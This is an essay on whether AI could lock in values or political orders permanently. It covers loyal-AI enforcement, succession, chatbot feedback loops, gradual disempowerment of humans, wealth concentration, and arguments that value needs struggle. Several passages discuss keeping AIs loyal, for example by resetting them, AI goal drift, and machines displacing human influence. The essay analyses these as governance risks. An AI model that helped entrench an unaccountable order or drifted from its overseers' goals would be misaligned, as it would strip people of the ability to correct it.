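Even a ruler nobody can overthrow eventually dies. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession. While free countries exist, such a state has to let its future leaders see the outside world or fall behind its rivals, and what they see there demoralises them. Caplan therefore considered any technology that solved the succession problem a great danger, along with any movement towards world government. An AI ruler would not need successors,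 and medicine might give human rulers the same advantage. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that an end to ageing would have kept the average dictator in power only four years longer, apparently because most dictators lose power for some other reason first.

Suppose four independent causes each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime then lasts about 25 years on average. If its leaders eliminate one cause, the average rises only to about 34 years, and if they eliminate three, to 100. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined yearly risk from all remaining causes must be below about one in 1.4 million. The argument that a regime could last that long therefore needs nearly every step to hold almost perfectly, because one neglected cause is enough to end the regime.

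Foreign powers have been among the most reliable causes of political change. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before its enemies destroyed it. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 prompted Japan, which had almost given up guns, to rearm, even though the fleet did not invade. A worldwide order would face no foreign powers. New technology has also undermined old values. Farming favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop at technological maturity. They might stop threatening the order earlier if its ruling institution were so strong that no invention could let a small faction match it.

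The remaining threat is natural disaster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use an estimate of one in 10,000 per century for the risk that a natural disaster destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63%. To last that long, the order would have to be much hardier than humanity is now, and they think it would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines running on nuclear power could keep running until the sky cleared.

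They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it would not need to change at all to last that long. The ageing sun will end complex life on Earth in perhaps one or two billion years, so a longer-lived order would have to spread to other stars, which requires some progress. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less certain of the argument about loyal AI because they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift.

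### Citizens who agree

A permanent order could rely on sincere support rather than fear. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s until every soldier, police officer and member of the Politburo was Stalin. A ruler with more advanced technology could design people's preferences without replacing their identities. Most minds in the future will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. MacAskill thinks a future dictator's subjects would probably support the regime sincerely, in which case the dictator would have no reason to watch them.

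The same technology could lock in values even without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's convictions might end it without meaning to. People might also alter themselves. A believer could remove their own capacity for doubt, and others might do the same under social pressure, to prove that they would never hold some shameful opinion.

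A government could start with only some of this technology. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks someone could perhaps begin the process today, before the technology for permanent rule exists.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the future could only be worthless or excellent, and each were now equally likely, the variance would fall by a third if events shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. On his estimate, then, a great deal would still be undecided in 2100.

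80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* gives a much lower figure for the worst case, a lasting totalitarian order. It roughly estimates the chance at below 1% over about the next century, partly because it gives a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to use it only a 5% chance of success. The article also reports Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within the next thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more. These numbers are compatible with MacAskill's because he also counts gentler kinds of lasting influence, such as which country leads the world after AGI or which groups settle the stars first.

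### Whether permanence favours tyranny

One reason for pessimism is the kind of person likely to end up in charge. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a person might torture enemies for entertainment. A dictator also never has to answer a moral critic, and ordinary mistakes would be harder to undo without outside correction.

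But the same technology can preserve a bill of rights as easily as a dictator's wishes. The example goals in *AGI and Lock-in* include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion. An AI could enforce a ban on slavery in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that some permanence may even be necessary, because if everything in a society can change, someone could later make bad values permanent.

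The mechanism is neutral in storage, since error correction works equally well on any text or mind, but less neutral in interpretation. A regime that wants obedience to a fixed doctrine can forbid arguments that might unsettle its AIs, while a society committed to finding out what is right has to allow those arguments and accept that its values may change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the possibility that all societies that pursue philosophy far enough would reach similar conclusions. In that case, only societies that refused to inquire could preserve a wide variety of values.

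Enforcement also favors unscrupulous people. Some methods for keeping AIs loyal, such as repeatedly resetting them to an earlier state, would be gravely wrong to use on human minds and may be wrong to use on AIs that can suffer. People who worry about this, or about privacy, would have fewer enforcement tools.

In the two-state example, the pessimist is right if good states can turn bad and bad ones never recover. An unscrupulous tyranny might make recovery almost impossible, while a free society could still vote to give up its freedom.

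A free society could reduce this risk without locking everything in place. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists all change except through a few approved channels, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, the army's AIs might obey any elected government but refuse an order to cancel an election. Voters could then change almost any law, but not the ones that protect their ability to vote.

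The protected rules could still be wrong, for instance about who counts as a voter. With this machinery, the American founders could have made their Constitution's protections for slaveholders as permanent as its protections for free speech. Such an error does more harm when nobody can correct it, so the case for permanence is strongest for a short list of rules whose value is very clear.

Most of the case for pessimism therefore depends on how the order begins. A dictator can seize power, but a proposal that offers something to many groups should attract more support. 80,000 Hours also expects fierce resistance to anyone attempting permanent tyranny. Neither point shows which kind of order would come first.

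In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers on the distant future underestimate democracies and markets. They point to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialisation but wrongly predicted that capitalism would end in crisis. Democratic governments built welfare states, broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil, and left workers far richer than in Marx's time. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to keep correcting errors, even in a civilisation spread over many planets, provided people adapt them. One problem they mention is that AI voters could easily copy themselves.

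Democracies have corrected serious errors that nobody knew in advance how to fix, but they did so while leaders were mortal, armies consisted of citizens, and foreign rivals were watching. A permanent order would remove all three conditions. This history is therefore better evidence that liberal societies can find their way through the transition to AGI than that they could recover from an established bad order.

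### Doubts that any order could be permanent

Bostrom thinks that a singleton will more likely than not emerge eventually. He notes that people have organised themselves in ever larger groups, from hunting bands to city-states, nation states and international bodies. He adds that better surveillance might make a singleton permanently stable. Wolf Tivy, editor-at-large of Palladium, replies in the magazine's *God Hates Singletons* that nothing so large could hold together.

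Tivy argues that a successful set of values changes the world until its own terms stop making sense. Americans in the eighteenth century had a clear idea of liberty, he says, but their success has made the idea ambiguous and sometimes harmful. Advanced AI would do this to every value much faster, and might make even the concept of a person obsolete.

An AI has to define its goals using other concepts, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that nobody knows what happens to the goals when those concepts shift. They suggest that the institution could consult judges who remember the original meaning and, if necessary, slow the changes that cause confusion. This might preserve the order, but only by letting society stagnate. Tivy's objection is stronger against a society that wants both endless discovery and fixed values than against one willing to give up further discovery.

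Tivy also expects a singleton to break up from within. It would need separate bodies to run its armies, industries and cities, and these would compete for resources even if they all had the same ultimate values. Some disputes could be settled only by experiment. If nobody could calculate whether factories or self-replicating machines were the better basis for an economy, supporters of each would have to build theirs to find out, and the two camps would become political rivals. With no foreign enemy to unite them, they would eventually fight, and the war would destroy any values that did not help to win it.

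This is a fair description of human governments, whose officials have careers, families and loyalties of their own. But an AI official that cared only about the common goal would give up its budget when another department could use the money better. If two such officials sincerely disagreed about which department should get the money, a central judge could decide. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that this makes the judge a single point of failure, and suggests having several judges who settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling.

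Tivy's last argument comes from logic. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for designs that would provably keep an AI's goals stable, and gave up. Tivy connects this failure with results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He takes these results as a sign that no mind can fully guarantee its own future conduct.

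They do limit what a system can prove about itself, but an institution does not need a proof to last a long time. It needs failures to be rare, which engineers can achieve by testing and by having several copies vote. Voting protects against errors that occur in copies separately, but copies of the same mind may all make the same mistake, like the lineages in Lo and Zhao's model that fail together. Tivy does not discuss this weakness. Judges with different designs would reduce the danger, though they might also disagree more often. Tivy has not shown that a permanent order is impossible, but the unsolved problem of shared errors is a good reason to doubt estimates that one could last trillions of years.

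If he is right, neither a tyranny nor a bill of rights could be permanent, and he expects "the law of the jungle" to return.

In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises a different worry, that a world government might decay with nobody outside to replace it. As programmers add features to a large piece of software, its parts come to depend on one another, and each change gets harder until someone has to rewrite the whole thing. Legal codes become tangled in the same way, and he thinks empires and firms also decay with age. He later added a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they grew older.

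An institution can decay without collapsing, however. Hanson notes that older firms grow more slowly but do not seem to die at a higher rate. Empires that fell usually had rebels or neighbours ready to take over, and the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would have neither, so it might become rigid and poor and still survive. Hanson's argument is better evidence that a permanent order would be disappointing than that it would end.

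### Convergence without a ruler

Values might also become uniform without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. Developers train a model on what people say, people adopt some of what the model tells them, and developers train the next model on what people now say. A user who hears their own opinion from a chatbot may mistake it for independent confirmation.

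In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number while each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI discounts the confidence of each person's stated belief by a factor *λ*₁, and people discount the AI's by a factor *λ*₂. Confidence that passes from the AI to the people and back returns multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

If this product is above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially as it circulates, while new measurements add comparatively little. The group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer that reflects its early errors. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people and one AI, factors just above 0.1 cause this failure. The theorem applies to people who never realise that they are counting the same evidence twice, and real people also tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets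 larger.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions taken from an online debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had only summarised their own views. On every topic, opinion gathered near one end of the scale. The simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and the experiment did not test how they would respond to new evidence.

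To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how widely users' concepts were spread across the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts connected with morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward at each of the three switches to a newer model version for which there was enough data to check.

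The effect on individuals was small and uncertain. Among the heaviest 1% of users, diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On those two, diversity fell with each new version by about a seventh of the standard deviation left unexplained by the analysis. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The main measure fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation, with a *p*-value of 0.07. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity drops with new versions, and they call their evidence preliminary.

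Even if the effect were firmly established, it would fall far short of civilisational lock-in. The study measured the range of ideas in people's chats, and did not test whether their beliefs were false or had become harder to change. Users could still read other things or switch to another company's model. Such a loop would matter more if it operated shortly before someone built a permanent order, because that order would then preserve whatever opinions had spread by accident.

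Researchers led by Morteza Dehghani at the University of Southern California argue that chatbots also make people's writing and reasoning more alike. They want developers to train models on more varied material. Randomised trials would show much more clearly whether the loop exists. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies, so that researchers outside the AI companies could run such trials.

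## States and economies that no longer need human work

Citizens could also lose their influence without a coup or any change in what they believe. If AI did all the work, people would live off what they owned or public payments, and neither employers nor governments would need them for anything practical. Machines could still serve human values, as in Carlsmith's example of the guard, but people have been able to insist on their values partly because others needed their labour.

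### What scarcity did for workers

In *The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture at the December 2025 workshop, Anton Korinek explains that medieval Europe had scarce land and plentiful labour. Populations grew until one more worker produced about as much as that worker ate, so the lords who held the land had the power. After the industrial revolution, factories could produce machines faster than the workforce could grow. Labour became scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. AI and robots would make labour as easy to reproduce as machinery. Once a machine can do a job, competition pushes the wage for that job towards the machine's cost.

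People might get little warning of this from wages. In a simulation that Korinek built with a co-author, wages rise at first, because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then fall sharply once machines do about 80% of tasks. That threshold depends on the model's inputs. Korinek also estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely mental work, so wages in much of the rest might hold up until capable robots were plentiful.

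In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the political side of this process "gradual disempowerment", in contrast to a sudden seizure of power by AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they could not run without people. To grow, a firm has to pay workers, who then have money to spend. A government needs productive taxpayers for its revenue and willing recruits for its army. Songs and ideas spread only if people like them.

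When machines do each of these things better, human interests can lose out without anyone deciding to abandon them. For example, a manager replaces staff because rival firms have done so, or a minister favours data centres over housing because data centres now pay most of the taxes. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, since the owners of automated firms can spend their wealth on influencing laws and opinion. Duvenaud told Wiblin that liberal democracy is an "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. He expects people in a machine-led economy to go from essential producers to "meddlesome parasites".

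Many governments already treat pensioners generously, although pensioners produce little. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. The example therefore shows that political rights can replace economic usefulness only while those rights last. Democracy may not need the conditions that first produced it, however. Workers' bargaining power may have won the vote, but courts, habits and constitutions may now protect it.

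*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways that protection could fail. It draws on the argument by economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AGI could give the state so much power to watch and control people that society no longer restrains it. It could also make private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy.

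*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume uninterrupted technological progress. A public backlash might interrupt that progress. To succeed, it would probably have to come early, while a strike could still stop production and soldiers could still refuse to fire.

### Competition between states

Rivalry with other states could make even a well-meaning government treat its citizens worse. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, including Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, make this argument in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), and MacInnes presented it at the July 2025 workshop. How a society is organised affects both how well its people live and how well it competes. States that compete badly lose territory or copy their rivals, so institutions go through a kind of natural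 selection. A technology that looks harmless can therefore lower welfare by giving an advantage to institutions that treat people badly.

Suppose a state survives only if it has at least 80% of the power of the strongest state that technology allows. At first the strongest possible state has a power of 100, and the best society with a power of at least 80 gives its people a welfare of 60. Then an invention makes two new societies possible, a delightful one with welfare 90 and power 80, and a harsh one with welfare 20 and power 150. A state now needs a power of at least 120 to survive. If the best society that can survive offers a welfare of 40, people end up worse off, even though the invention made a much better life possible.

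The historical cases go back to bronze-working, which centralised power. Farming, which Assadi also uses, is a larger example. Industrialisation complicates the pattern because it eventually favoured states that taught their people to read and let them move and trade freely. So competition between states does not consistently harm citizens, and MacInnes's argument needs a reason to expect that the next technology will. Gradual Disempowerment gives the reason that, with AI, states would no longer benefit militarily or economically from having healthy, educated citizens.

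Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition forces people through it. Schaeffer could not tell whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. Its premises are close to truisms, but its conclusion holds only when competition is strong enough that a kinder and slightly weaker state cannot survive.

In the next talk, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied to MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread when successful players multiply or others imitate them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, there can be an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare.

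A standard repeated game, simpler than an evolutionary model, shows one way for two rivals to sustain such an equilibrium. Each year, each state either protects its citizens or squeezes them to gain an advantage over the other. The payoffs to the two governments are:

| | The other protects | The other squeezes |
|---|---|---|
| **This state protects** | 3 | 1 |
| **This state squeezes** | 4 | 2 |

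In a single year, a state gains more by squeezing its citizens, whatever the other state does. But suppose each state protects its citizens as long as the other does, and squeezes them forever after a breach. A state that starts squeezing first gains 1 in that year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the losses outweigh the gain when *d*/(1 − *d*) is above 1, or *d* is above one half. Even moderately patient governments would therefore keep protecting their citizens.

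This works only if each state can see what the other is doing, and if no single breach is decisive. If a year's head start in AI let one side disarm the other, the disarmed side could not punish it later. The number of states also matters. If each state has a 1% chance each year of coming under a government that squeezes regardless of the consequences, the first such government would appear after about 50 years on average with two states, but after about a year and a half with 100.

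In a two-player model described by Dafoe (2022), rivals keep raising the risk until one gives up, and each expects to sacrifice a third of the prize's value. A rational leader who thought the gain from winning was as large as the loss from nuclear war would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe notes that the players in this model do not race all the way to the bottom, but he warns that actual leaders may do worse because they can be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or believe that their own side is the careful one. If leaders sacrificed their citizens' welfare in such a contest, a two-state world might preserve some of that welfare but still lose a great deal of it.

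### Living from property

After the 2025 workshop, Duvenaud summed up the best available plan as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. If those rights hold, people who own part of the automated economy could live on its profits forever, as long as their assets stay productive and the state enforces their ownership. They would also have to avoid spending the assets, since nobody could earn them back by working.

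Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past. They argue that when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots that can swing the hammers would remove this check on the concentration of wealth. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40% in developed countries, would then rise towards 100%.

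Incomes would then be as unequal as the ownership of productive assets. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. As an example, Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

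About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so secure property rights would give them nothing to live on. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. AI is unlikely to make either much more valuable.

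Ownership would also shift towards whoever saved most. If two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year, but one spends 5% of its wealth each year and the other 2%, the thriftier family will be about 13 times as rich after a century. The other family will still be more than a million times richer than when it started, so, like a slower-growing value system, it can live well as long as its property is safe. A family that spent everything would be far worse off, because it would have no wages from which to start again.

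Rich investors may also earn higher returns, because most people cannot buy shares in private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending their inheritance, and they note that AI agents may be able to commit to a policy more easily than people can. A trust with an AI manager could follow a dead founder's investment rules indefinitely, which would be a small, private form of lock-in.

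Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticises the essay for conflating several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether investors earn different returns. These are indeed separate questions. Even if labour's share of income fell to zero, inequality could hold steady at a high level, provided that small savers could pool their money, earn the same returns as the rich and save as much.

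A deeper problem is that property rights depend on other people's behaviour. Shareholders receive dividends because courts order companies to pay them and police enforce the orders. An automated police force would need no popular support, so small owners would depend on whoever controlled it. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power through their ability to destroy, as well as through being needed for production. They hope that, with some imagination, people can keep this kind of power spread widely enough to have a say in how laws are written. They compare this effort to going to the gym, which people took up after their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

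The comparison is appealing, but it is hard to see what the exercise would be. Trammell and Patel's example is a worker who could threaten to release a virus. The lasting institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* would watch for weapons of mass destruction before almost anything else, and most citizens would want them to. A society that gave everyone the means to do serious damage would also be unlikely to last long. Ordinary voting rights are safer, but they work only if the people and machines with weapons obey the result.

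### Paying everyone

Public payments could support people who own nothing. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which prepares for economic disruption from AI, pointed out that a global basic income would be expensive. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, or roughly 70% of what the world now produces. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would take about 7%.

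Optimists answer that 1% of a vast AI economy would be enough, but $80 trillion would be 1% of output only if the economy were about 70 times its present size. Reaching that size would take about 23 years at 20% annual growth and 144 years at 3%. During those years, many people might lose their wages while the payment was still a heavy burden on everyone else. By the time it was cheap, the recipients might have little leverage left to demand it. This is a reason to write the entitlement into law early, perhaps as a share of output that starts small in dollars and grows with the economy.

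A payment fixed in dollars could also lose its value. Korinek stresses that what matters to people is the price of what they consume compared with their income. Growing food takes a lot of energy, and data centres and robot factories would compete for that energy, which could make food more expensive. A basic income might then buy little food, even if it could buy any amount of software.

Governments now rely mainly on taxes on labour, so they would need something else to tax. Korinek expects them to shift first to taxing consumption and ultimately to taxing the accumulation of AI capital. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in one way, as long as democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They also consider a legal minimum on spending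 by the rich and a maximum on spending by the poor, who might otherwise use up the assets that they and their descendants will always have to live on.

Capital can leave, though, and automation would make leaving easier. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or after one year at a 100% return. Robot factories would not have to be near skilled workers, and some might operate at sea or in space. Tax havens stay small today because their populations are small. An automated haven could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it, which would also upset any equilibrium that depended on having only two powers.

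Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid tax, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them could not pay for much at first. This limit also affects poor countries. They have been catching up partly by equipping underemployed workers with imported machinery, and they lose that advantage when workers are no longer useful. Their people would then depend on transfers from countries where they cannot vote. Trammell and Patel call redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global capital tax.

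### Unequal relations that are still good

Richard Ngo, who also spoke at the July 2025 workshop, expects future beings to be enormously unequal in intelligence and power, and asks what a good version of that inequality would be like. He therefore thinks people should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like that between parent and child. A small child cannot bargain with its parents or threaten them, but it often does well because they care about it.

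When a member of the audience asked how to "bootstrap love and care", Ngo answered, according to Schaeffer's notes, that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He was trying to combine it with modern egalitarianism, and said there was a lot of work to do. At the same workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested a practical first step: filling the internet with examples of AIs acting on good values, so that future models learn from them as children learn from moral fables.

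Evolution gave parents strong feelings for their children, and neighbours, schools and courts step in when those feelings fail. Children's dependence is also temporary, so parents have some reason to think about how their adult children will judge them. People who lived among much more capable AIs might never catch up unless they changed their own minds and bodies. Their position would be closer to that of very old parents whose children manage their money. Many families handle this well, but some children take the money, and the law has to protect the parents.

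AI systems that sincerely cared about people would not need to be paid or threatened into helping them, but that care would still have to survive copying, retraining and competition. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection preserves helpful behaviour only while humans control something the machines need. In the future Ngo describes, the machines would have to keep helping after humans lose that control. This would require a way to keep the AIs' values from drifting and enough protection from rivals that generous systems are not displaced.

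Generosity to humans could at least become so cheap that competition would hardly select against it. In an economy 10,000 times as large as today's, paying every living person $100,000 a year would take about 0.07% of output. If an economy growing at 20% a year reinvested that much less than its rivals, its growth rate would fall by roughly 0.014 percentage points, and a rival would need more than 30,000 years to build a hundredfold lead.

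Supporting people takes space as well as money, and machines could otherwise cover the Earth with solar panels. But the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so AIs that could build elsewhere in the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. Caring about its inhabitants even a little could be enough for them to accept that loss, though AIs that did not care at all would have no reason to.

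## William James at Chautauqua and the argument that value needs struggle

Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that even if people kept secure incomes, a protected Earth and the lasting goodwill of the machines, their world would not be worth having, because it would lack striving and real stakes. The American psychologist and philosopher William James was drawn to this idea in the 1890s, after a week at Chautauqua, which seemed to him a small sample of utopia.

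In his lecture "What Makes a Life Significant", in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*, James (1899) describes his visit to Chautauqua, a lakeside summer resort devoted to education and religion. Its many thousands of residents had a college, a chorus of 700 voices, every sort of sport, kindergartens, daily lectures and constantly running soda fountains. The resort had no poverty, drunkenness or crime, and no police. James came for a day out of curiosity and was so charmed that he stayed for a week.

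On leaving Chautauqua, James was astonished to catch himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" He wanted something savage to restore the balance, even something as bad as a massacre, and he complained of "this atrocious harmlessness of all things". He decided that Chautauqua lacked danger, because good had won so completely there that no trace of the battle remained. He feared that the whole world was becoming dull, since reformers everywhere were working towards the same ideals.

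Then, from a train near Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the edge of an iron structure and realised he had been judging life as a distant spectator. Miners, firemen and railway workers showed courage every day, but he had overlooked it because he expected to find heroism in books. For a time he agreed with Tolstoy that labouring people lead the deepest lives, but that view did not satisfy him either. Walter Wyckoff, who had worked as an unskilled labourer on a demolition gang, reported that the men took no pride in the job and longed for the signal to stop. Their lives were full of struggle, yet James thought nobody should want to remain in such a life.

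James concludes that a life becomes significant when someone pursues an ideal with courage and endurance. By an ideal he means a conscious aim that is new to the person who holds it, so staying out of the gutter can be an ideal for one person and a habit for another. Neither an ideal nor endurance is enough alone, because every daydreamer has ideals and endurance without one is drudgery. So the lecture is weak support for premise 5. James tells his audience that changes in society will make no vital difference to their descendants, because people will always have the chance to struggle for some ideal.

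James assumed that people would always need to make an effort. He had in mind changes in the distribution of wealth, and he did not consider machines that could do every task. Near the end he quotes Fitzjames Stephen, who imagined future people passing through life like passengers on a ship too large for them to feel the waves. They would have pleasant conversation and know very little about the sea.

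John Stuart Mill had a similar worry before James did. In his *Autobiography*, he describes asking himself in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for happened at once, and answering "No!" He had made reform his aim in life partly because nobody could finish it, so it could not run out as a source of happiness. Once he imagined it finished, he lost interest in the work too and was miserable for months.

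Mill came to suspect that the flaw in his life was a flaw in life itself. If everyone were free and comfortable, pleasures no longer "kept up by struggle and privation" might cease to be pleasures. He also worried that composers would run out of beautiful tunes, a fear he later compared to worrying that the sun would burn out. A seven-note scale allows about 80 quadrillion sequences of 20 notes, so if only one in a million were beautiful, there would still be 80 billion beautiful tunes.

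Mill found his answer in Wordsworth's poems, which he read in 1828. They introduced him to a joy in nature and ordinary feeling that had no connection with struggle and that every improvement in human life would enrich. His earlier "No!" was also poor evidence about utopia. He admits that nothing pleased him at the time, and a person in that mood would probably expect little joy from any good news.

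James's relief and Mill's fear suggest at least four arguments for premise 5. People often treat them as one, but they depend on different premises and fail for different reasons.

### Boredom

The psychological argument has two premises. People without serious challenges become bored or destructive, and a settled, kind world would have none.

Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) gave this argument its best-known modern form. He had argued that liberal democracy had defeated its rivals and might be the last form of government, and he worried about the people who would live under it. Nietzsche's "last man" is content with comfort and small pleasures and does not want to become better. Fukuyama thought people also have *thymos*, a need for others to recognise their worth, which comfort does not satisfy. Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026), a review of his memoir, recalls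 his 1989 prediction that the end of history would be "a very sad time", in which economic calculation and technical problem-solving would replace daring and idealism.

He also feared something worse than sadness: if an earlier generation has already won the just cause, he wrote, people will struggle against that cause because they cannot imagine living without struggle. In the two-state example, this would raise *a*, the chance that a good state turns bad in any century. Boredom would threaten how long a good world lasted as well as how good it was. But bored citizens could do little against an order that loyal machines defended.

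Recent politics gives his argument only limited support. Fukuyama, in *Boredom at the End of History, Part I*, notes that Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, had recorded 18 consecutive years of decline. But the countries that have slipped include Myanmar and El Salvador, where people have had plenty of hardship to struggle against. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Quillette's *Chaos at the End of History* (2024), ranks ennui in a rich and peaceful democracy low on the list of problems and adds, "We should all have such ennui." That is sensible advice about priorities today, but it would be less comforting in a world that had already solved the other problems.

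The philosopher Bernard Williams made a more ambitious claim in his essay "The Makropulos Case". He argued that anyone with a settled character would eventually run out of "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as the wish to write a novel. He distinguished these from desires that people have only on the assumption that they will go on living, such as the desire for food or pain relief. The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine has used an elixir to reach the age of 342. Everything has become joyless to her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

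Critics have found this too pessimistic. Corliss Lamont pointed out that he had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it, and many other pleasures return when the appetite for them does. Connie Rosati observed that some people seem to find nearly everything interesting, so whether a long life becomes tedious depends on who is living it. Williams also seems to have assumed that the number of human projects is fixed, although people keep creating new ones, and people don't make friends to complete their knowledge of friendship. Some of the critics' examples would not survive in a world run by capable machines, which might cure new diseases before any person could make a project of them, but novels and friendships would be safer.

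Theologians have the same problem with heaven. Many now prefer a heaven in which the blessed keep developing, partly because it sounds less dull. *In Defence of Inactivity* (Hill 2018) argues that a heaven without progress avoids boredom better than one with it. If Hill is right, having nothing left to accomplish need not be boring.

Survey evidence at first seems to favour Fukuyama. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, used the 2007 Gallup World Poll, which covered more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. Interviewers asked whether people felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries reported more meaning. The Dish's *Rich In Meaning* (2014) quotes a report that places Sierra Leone, Togo, Laos and Senegal near the top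 for meaning. Suicide rates were higher in rich countries.

But people in the richer countries were also less religious, more educated and more individualistic, and had fewer children, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. Religion accounted for part of the gap in meaning even after Oishi and Diener controlled for the other three factors. They suggest that religion helps people make sense of extreme hardship. A rich society that stayed religious might therefore keep much of the meaning.

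The pattern also reverses within countries, since Americans who are more satisfied with their lives tend to find them more meaningful. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of such studies, reports a correlation of −0.33 between countries' average meaning and average satisfaction, so either average accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Even in the richest country in the poll, many people had to earn a living, and people still fell ill and died, so the survey could not measure what happens when those pressures end.

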